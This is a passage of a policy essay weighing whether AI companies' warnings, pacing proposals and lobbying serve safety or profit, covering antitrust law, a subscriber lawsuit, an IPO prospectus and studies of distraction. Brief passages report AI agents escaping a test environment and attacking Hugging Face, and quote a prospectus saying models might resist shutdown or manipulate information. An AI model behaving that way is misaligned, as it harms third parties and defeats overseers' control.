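| Startups exempt, six-week delay | none | $5m | $115m | $120m loss |

With these numbers, the large developer breaks even at a delay of about five weeks if the rule covers everyone. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figures, and even the companies would have to guess *R*.

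A growing firm eventually loses its exemption. SB 53's exemption ends at $500 million in revenue, and the hypothetical $5 million would be 1% of that, a nuisance but hardly a barrier. Exemptions can also protect fewer firms over time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will later apply to much smaller firms, because the frontier keeps moving. A large developer could therefore lose money on a rule at first and gain from it years later.

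Some gains have nothing to do with rivals. The *Framework* proposes that developers who accept private certification should get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. A company might want that protection even if it had no competitors. R Street mentions that companies may also help write a law because they expect a harsher one if they stay away. The developer that loses $20 million in the example might still support the bill if it thought the alternative would cost $200 million. In that case, the danger to the public is a weak rule, and the entry barrier may not matter much.

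President Trump asked why industry leaders would want regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). If he is right about the effect, that would undermine the usual accusation of greed, because the companies supporting such regulation would lose far more than they could gain from the loss of a few competitors. Anyone who agrees with him must either drop the accusation or argue that the companies secretly hope for milder rules.

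### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

A strict law can make a market more concentrated. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits what companies may do with personal data, took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg compared which outside suppliers of web technology, such as advertising and analytics services, more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after that date. One week after the law took effect, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. Google's and Facebook's services gained relative to the rest.

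The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study measured websites' choices of supplier, not the suppliers' compliance costs. A website that might get into trouble over a supplier's misconduct had good reason to choose a well-known one, so large suppliers could have gained even if every small one could afford to comply. An AI testing law might have the same effect if banks and hospitals decided that only the biggest developers were safe to buy from. Exempting startups wouldn't prevent this, and might even make customers warier of them.

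None of this shows that Google or Facebook sought the law, so it falls short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

### Why slowing down together could pay

AI companies could also profit without any new rule by agreeing to compete less. In an ordinary cartel, competitors produce less so they can charge more. AI developers could instead agree to improve their models more slowly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers each earn $5 billion a year from subscriptions. Each spends $2 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to avoid falling behind the other. Neither wins customers from the other, because both improve at the same speed. If they agree to release only one model a year, each saves $2 billion annually, while subscribers pay the same price for an older product. Neither could slow down alone, because its customers would leave for the other's better model.

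A developer that sincerely wants more time for safety work has the same problem. In July 2026, employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Companies would therefore probably want to slow down together whether they were motivated by greed or by fear of AI's risks.

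In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the terms used above, he expects it to shrink *D*, because a delay costs less when competitors are waiting too. He presents coordination as a way for companies to afford caution, though it could also let them profit from it.

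The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would benefit Anthropic and other established firms at the expense of newcomers. Burdensome regulation could well have that effect. But a slowdown that bound only the leaders would give everyone behind them time to catch up. Outsiders who keep competing are the usual reason cartels fail, so the leaders would need a way to restrain them too. The article quotes Amodei's statement that the best method of pacing is regulation of all American frontier developers, which would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A cartel would want such regulation, but so would anyone who thought a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe.

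### The request for an antitrust waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei knew that his second step might violate it. He wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

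AI companies seem to have widened their request. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption could make them a great deal of money because it would let them limit what they sell, whereas a waiver for conversations about safety would let them warn one another about dangerous faults.

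The phrase in Koenig's headline comes from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Economic theory gives his suspicion some support. The exemption would let the leading companies agree to compete less, and the regulation could keep out newcomers who would otherwise take advantage of the reduced competition. This argument depends on the regulation being a real obstacle to newcomers.

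Officials from the previous administration were sceptical too. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also thought existing law was sufficient, but offered a meeting to any laboratory with a specific concern.

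Khan and Kanter's argument works best for dangers that a company can remove from its own product. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its maker can fix it, and customers and courts can punish a maker that doesn't. Amodei is worried about dangers that come from other companies' systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Hugging Face had not chosen to take that risk, and Anthropic could not have protected it by being more careful itself. If the next such accident could be much worse, each company has an interest in how fast the others move. The prospect of liability might still make a developer careful, but only if the developer could pay for the damage.

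### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to a slowdown when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared, and they trace the agreement to the employees' statement in July. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

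The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between the companies. In a passage quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they say that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". According to Huamani, they do not object to a company that slows down on its own, and according to Fortune, they accept the companies' right to ask for regulation or even for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, evidently believes the warning about AI at least as firmly as the defendants do, since he said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety.

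The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement and that subscribers lost something as a result. Four executives who praise the same idea in public may have agreed to something or may simply share an opinion, and Altman referred to federal requirements in his reply. The court has not yet reached either question. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that a federal judge in California had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants. The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether anyone broke the law.

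The companies can point out that some lawmakers asked for what the subscribers call illegal. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to work together and immediately agree on a framework for pacing development. They wrote that coordinated action was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The statement shows that the idea did not come only from people who might profit, but it does not protect the companies from federal antitrust law.

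A waiver from the FTC or the Justice Department might not have prevented the lawsuit either. Mondaq notes that agency guidance governs only how the agency enforces the law. Courts may find it persuasive in private lawsuits but do not have to follow it, and an agency cannot create a new exemption by itself. Companies can get certainty only from Congress, which may explain why they went there.

### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

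American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without examining their effects. These include price fixing and "naked" limits on output, which serve no purpose except to reduce competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court considered the limit naked, the companies probably could not defend it on safety grounds.

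The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so it made no difference whether the engineers were sincere.

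In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the result doesn't show what antitrust lawyers in general think. One expert recalled a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies had the authority or expertise to trade competition for safety. One opponent of an exemption wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

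The guidance that most of the panel wanted does not yet exist. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complains that the agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the previous administration without replacing them. The agencies were working on an update by July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of prosecution may deter companies from clearly beneficial joint safety tests. An article in Lawfare proposes that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, or that Congress protect it by law, as it has for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

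What companies agree on is the best guide to whether their agreement serves safety or profit. The agencies said in a 2014 policy statement that sharing technical details of a cyberattack is unlikely to break the law, and a Mondaq article suggests the same reasoning could apply to flaws in AI models, incident reports and defensive techniques. Developers can exchange all of these and still compete as hard as before. But companies that agree on release dates, training budgets or the pace of development have stopped competing over them. Holland & Knight similarly considers companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable to be in a much better position than companies that promise to slow down together.

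Amodei's proposal falls on the risky side of that line, but its design would still matter. Holland & Knight describes one version with checkpoints. If a model could break into software on its own at more than a certain rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety tests before going further. A developer that passed early could move ahead of the others, so companies would still have a reason to compete on safety. A fixed limit of one new model a year would remove that reason, because it would hold back a safe developer as much as a careless one. It would also save both of them money.

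The *Framework* recommends that developers share information through a government body or other third party, since direct exchanges might break antitrust law. An intermediary could warn every developer about a dangerous fault without revealing anyone's launch plans. Letting outside companies see the safety standards and join on the same terms would also help distinguish the agreement from a cartel, which would have good reason to keep them out.

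Another test would be whether the companies spent more on safety as they slowed down. An agreement to slow down would free researchers, money and computing power that now go into the race. Amodei writes that pacing must not be "an empty exercise" and that developers have to use the extra time for safety. If they did, their safety spending should rise. If it stayed flat while profits rose and subscribers kept paying the same price, the companies would find it hard to show that the slowdown was for safety.

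## Do warnings of catastrophe sell AI products or distract from other harms?

An AI company could profit from a warning even if no law or agreement followed. Customers might assume that a dangerous product must be powerful, and investors might trust a company that publicly discusses the risks. Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already causes, which would benefit AI companies whether or not they intended it.

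### Danger as advertising

In the 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a seller's claims about a product at face value and turns them into dire warnings. For example, a social media company tells advertisers that it can shape what people want, and a critic warns that the company can control minds. If neither has checked whether the targeting works, the critic is spreading the company's sales pitch.

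Vinsel's targets were academics, journalists and film-makers, whereas executives who warn about their own products are both seller and critic. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology economy, finds this combination new. She observes in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* that AI companies call their technology both world-changing and dangerous, whereas companies that went public in the dotcom boom could promise "big, safe growth".

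Repeating a seller's claim is hype only if the claim is exaggerated. Vinsel wrote his essay before ChatGPT existed. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems, so someone who warned then that AI agents could hack was describing a recent event.

His idea also fits some warnings better than others. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon must know a good deal of biology, so warning about that risk also implies that the model is capable. But *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company also told prospective shareholders its models might "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information". A bank is unlikely to want software that does either, however capable it is.

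### The timing of alarming findings

In April 2026 David Sacks accused Anthropic of timing its alarming findings to its product releases. Jensen Huang made a broader version of the charge in September, saying that people were discussing cybersecurity because the industry had products to launch. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was more cautious. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, she told the BBC that September's warnings from inside Anthropic shocked her, but that some of them might be publicity ahead of AI companies' share offerings.

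Some warnings do coincide with product releases. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the public learned the same day that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's safety policy explains the timing. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which is critical of the company, describes its promise since 2023 to test each model for dangerous capabilities and hold it back until suitable safeguards were in place. A company that keeps such a promise will have its most worrying results ready when the product is ready. If it published them much later, customers would be using the model without knowing what the tests had found.

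The testing policy explains why the findings existed at that moment, but not all of the publicity. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also gave TIME an interview, which a testing policy does not require, and said the model might help someone make "something like COVID".

The events of September 2026 are harder to explain by policy. Jacob Coxon resigned on the 8th. Two days later Anthropic published a report on people who had misused Claude for weapons development, hacking and fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Amodei called for a slowdown on the 12th, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. The sequence looks like a campaign, although Coxon, who wanted a pause, was an unlikely person to start one. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic said its call for a slower pace concerned future models able to automate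 AI research completely, not Opus 5.5. Soon afterward OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, on safety grounds, which was poor advertising for that model.

Sacks would need more than a few matching dates to show that companies time their warnings to model releases, because the leading developers release models so often. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. If a company released a model every 60 days, and a critic counted any warning within 14 days before or after a release as suspicious, a warning published on a random date would have about a 47% chance (28 days in 60) of looking planned. A fair test would list all of a company's warnings, exclude the safety reports that accompany releases by policy, and check whether the rest cluster around launches more than chance would predict.

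The timing of warnings relative to Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) is even weaker evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October, so any warning it gave in those five months could be described as coming "just before the IPO".

### What customers pay for

Amodei agrees that safety is good for business, but his explanation is almost the opposite of Vinsel's. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. On this account, customers pay for the care a company takes, and the danger matters only because it makes that care worth paying for. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand.

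Most of the available figures on customers don't measure whether warnings of catastrophe sell AI products. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes the consultancy's survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. They most often judged success by productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). But a buyer who measures success by productivity may still have chosen a supplier for its reputation.

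Prices suggest that reputation gives an AI company only limited protection from competition. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent there. It cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, when its warnings were loudest, though OpenAI had made a much deeper cut in July. Customers may have paid extra for Claude because it was safer, because it was better at writing code, or because their staff already knew how to use it. These figures don't show which reason mattered, and there is no good evidence on whether a warning of catastrophe has ever won an AI company a customer.

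### A moat made of money

Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who thinks the companies' caution is meant to please investors, argues that they would gain even if Congress did nothing. According to the Los Angeles Times, he says the giants can present themselves as the safest bet to shareholders and to the chip makers and cloud companies that profit from selling them computing power. If money and chips both go to the companies that seem safest, smaller developers will run short of both. Rolfes called this "a wall or a moat" and thought it "genius".

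Rolfes thinks the danger is real. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he calls AI agents that go wrong "a real investment risk" because a failure could bring lawsuits, tighter rules and a loss of trust among business customers. An investor who believes this has good reason to prefer a careful company. The moat Rolfes describes could therefore come from accurate judgements about which developers are least likely to cause an expensive accident.

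Anthropic's size is a simpler explanation for much of what he describes. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic has committed since late 2025 to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and Google and Amazon are its shareholders, suppliers and resellers. They would value a customer that large even if it never mentioned safety. Anthropic also wasn't short of money when the September warnings came. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had about $131 billion of it, though he expects it to need more for its computing contracts.

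### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus is a useful check on the marketing theory because the company writes it for people deciding whether to buy its shares. Anthropic's supports the theory a little, since the company writes that building safe AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

Most of the relevant passages suggest that caution about AI risk could hurt Anthropic's business. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive" and says the returns on that spending are unclear. Anthropic also warned that its precautions might let less cautious rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. Falling behind would soon reduce its sales, because more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

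Anthropic also lists its political positions as a risk. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), it thinks its views on AI safety could lead governments to single it out for investigations, stricter enforcement than its rivals face, or worse treatment over contracts and visas. Some of this had already happened. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, in February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Department of Defense designated it a supply chain risk. The direct loss is small because government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue. Anthropic worries more that commercial customers and partners will be put off too.

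In its prospectus, Anthropic describes regulation as a threat, writing that a serious accident at any leading developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wants the public as frightened as possible, and more consistent with a wish for moderate rules now instead of harsh ones later.

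Lawyers write the risk sections of IPO filings, and they have reason to be gloomy because shareholders can sue a company that hides a known danger. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks. Anthropic's list is still unusually long at 93 pages, compared with about 38 for SpaceX, which owns a rival developer.

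Readers disagree about how frightening Anthropic's prospectus is. Reporters thought it extraordinary that a company selling shares would mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at all. Mowshowitz, who thinks those risks are real, complained that Anthropic mentioned them only briefly, played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. Both reactions are reasonable, because the prospectus is far more alarming than other companies' prospectuses but far less alarming than the essays by Anthropic's chief executive. If Anthropic's executives believed that fear attracts investors, the prospectus would probably be more frightening than the essays.

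### How share prices moved

When markets reopened on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, an index of chip makers fell 6% in early trading and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 1.7%, The Straits Times reported. Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

Other companies' shares rose that day. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet gained, and suggests that investors expected them to profit from spending less on AI equipment. The largest gains went to cybersecurity companies. CrowdStrike rose 15% and Palo Alto Networks 13%, according to Exame's *A aposta de US$ 1 trilhão da IA enfrenta seu primeiro teste* (2026).

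These movements are weak evidence about the companies that gave the warning, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares. SoftBank's fall is ambiguous because Altman had just ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, which would disappoint OpenAI's shareholders whatever his reason. Amodei had also proposed a slowdown, which could reduce chip makers' sales even if investors thought the danger he described was imaginary.

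Economists would normally use an event study to measure how news like this affects share prices. They estimate the return each share would have had without the news, subtract it from the actual return, and average the difference over many similar events. One Monday's prices are not enough to test whether warnings of danger raise share prices. That test would need many warnings made without any proposal to build less.

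### Does talk of extinction make people care less about present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks "are not constructive". The editorial assumes that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

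*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics who say talk of extinction distracts from present harms have to show that some effect exists, that the talk caused it, and that it distracts from those harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for investment in AI than talk of extinction, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then made people more worried about extinction. It grants that warnings could distract if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly played down current harms.

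Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

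One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. In the first experiment, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so participants in the second experiment rated likelihood and impact separately, and those in the third rated capability, likelihood and impact.

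The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted *P* value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
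| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates rose, though only one rise was statistically clear. The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and a critic could fairly call it a sign of distraction. The larger third experiment did not replicate it. Its published figures imply a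 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not one of 0.42.

The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the finding, given more carefully in the text, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants were also not very preoccupied with extinction in the first place. In the third experiment, whichever headlines they had read, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms more likely.

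The experiments asked participants to rate harms that the researchers had named, which limits what they show about distraction. Someone who has read about extinction may give bias a high score when asked about it but never bring it up unprompted. Reading five headlines in one sitting also differs from following years of news coverage. And the participants were members of the public, who do not choose which bills a committee hears or which stories an editor runs. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

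### Does it take up institutions' time?

Discussion of extinction can take up an institution's time even if its members still care about other harms. If a committee has ten days for hearings on AI and uses three for extinction, it has seven left for other matters, unless the alarm leads it to hold more hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

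Research topics offer a partial measure of whether warnings of catastrophe distract from other harms. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that academics who denounce technology's harms tend to study the latest hyped invention instead of those harms. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for safety topics in papers from leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. False information and discrimination were the most common, well ahead of misuse by criminals or weapon makers. Mental health and the loss of human skills had almost vanished, with 10 papers among 18,000 in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies and researchers prefer problems that the law already covers or that are easy to measure. They do not blame talk of extinction, but they did not count papers on AI escaping human control, so their figures cannot show whether that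 subject displaced research on other harms.

Politicians have not forgotten present harms either. CNN found that nearly 8% of video campaign ads mentioned data centres by August 2026, up from 1% a year earlier, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. The count ended before the September warnings, so it cannot show whether they drew attention away from present harms. In Britain, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports, the House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, so at least some legislators had accepted the distraction argument. This evidence is too limited to show how much attention warnings of extinction have taken from other harms in parliaments or newsrooms.

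Critics could also argue that extinction is a convenient subject for companies because talking about it doesn't lead to lasting public action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a message-testing study of 1,063 people by staff of campaigning organisations, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced such action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, a company that feared an angry public would rather have campaigners talk about extinction. However, the finding predates Coxon's resignation, and the response to his post suggests that extinction can hold the public's attention, at least for a while.

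The critics' best reply is that warnings affect which remedies people consider, even if they take no time away from other subjects. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare a text by a research institute that predicts extinction, a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, and a statement of principles from Timnit Gebru's institute. They argue that the first encourages centralised control, that Andreessen's manifesto rejects regulation, and that some of the scholars who stress present harms come to see reform as futile. Each account makes the future seem more settled than it is. Sarah Shoker's complaint about military AI shows how this could matter. A legislature might spend more time on AI than ever and still pass a law on testing new models that does nothing about the systems armies already use. To show that warnings caused this, a critic would need to find a bill that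 lawmakers narrowed or dropped because of them, and Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison was not designed to find one.

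## What have AI companies asked lawmakers to do?

A company's record on specific bills is a better guide to what it wants than its general statements about regulation, and that record should differ between the two kinds of capture. A company that wants an entry barrier would likely support strict bills, oppose exemptions for smaller firms, and spend money to elect politicians who will pass such bills. If it wants weak rules, it would likely praise regulation in general but oppose bills that would bind it, and try to stop the states from acting while Congress does nothing. A company sincerely worried about safety would also likely support strict bills, so one has to read the details to distinguish it from a company seeking an entry barrier.

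AI companies have commented on four measures enough for their positions to be compared. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is and adds further duties for makers of general-purpose models. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. The fourth was a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025.

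### OpenAI

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should not hold back small startups or open-source projects.

A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter duties under the AI Act. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, the company argued that GPT-3, an early language model, was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. On that view, those customers would bear the heaviest duties. TIME noted that Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. Critics often cite the documents as proof of hypocrisy. But OpenAI wrote the paper about eight months before Altman testified, and GPT-3 was probably too weak to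 need the licence he proposed.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is better evidence for the critics. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with the safety of frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision in its letter. Daniel Kokotajlo and another former employee wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once lawmakers were considering an actual bill. No federal bill was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was choosing to have no law, although preferring federal law is a respectable position.

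In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if developers needed the government's approval before releasing a model. This was nearly the opposite of his request two years earlier for licensing, which is a form of prior approval. OpenAI had already proposed in March 2025 that the government relieve it of some regulation in return for its cooperation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) calls the company's recent lobbying a "far cry" from when Altman came to Washington to support broad regulation. By May 2025 Chinese competitors had caught up a good deal and the new administration disliked AI rules, so Altman may have changed his mind or simply adjusted to his audience.

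Altman changed position again in 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), OpenAI's lobbyists discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for sharing information in the third quarter. Altman publicly supported consistent federal requirements in September, and by the end of November OpenAI was asking for binding limits. OpenAI's record from 2024 to 2025 fits weak-rule capture well, but its present position does not. Nobody will know how firm that position is until OpenAI has to take a side on a strict federal bill.

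### Anthropic

Anthropic's record matches its public statements more closely, except on California's SB 1047. In July 2023 Dario Amodei recommended to the Senate that new and more powerful models be tested and audited. When SB 1047 proposed similar requirements a year later, Anthropic asked for a weaker bill. It wanted the state to drop a planned agency and to rely mainly on penalties after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards in advance. Legislators accepted many of its changes. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Reporters have sometimes called that letter an endorsement, which overstates his support.

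Amodei explains this caution in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic decided to push for transparency first. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and lawmakers could use that evidence to write better-targeted laws later. Anthropic later supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited Anthropic, a young company that would have had to obey the stricter law.

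In the same essay, Amodei says transparency alone is no longer enough. He proposes a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. An approved outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release, but only because of these dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft. For medicines, Amodei asks for faster approval, because he worries that regulators will be too slow for the drugs AI helps to discover. Faster approval would help companies that buy AI for medical research.

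His two later essays extend the proposal from finished products to the way companies build them. In September Amodei asked governments to make other frontier developers accept the embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic had promised to admit. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises what each would require:

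1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks during training and internal use, as well as before selling it.
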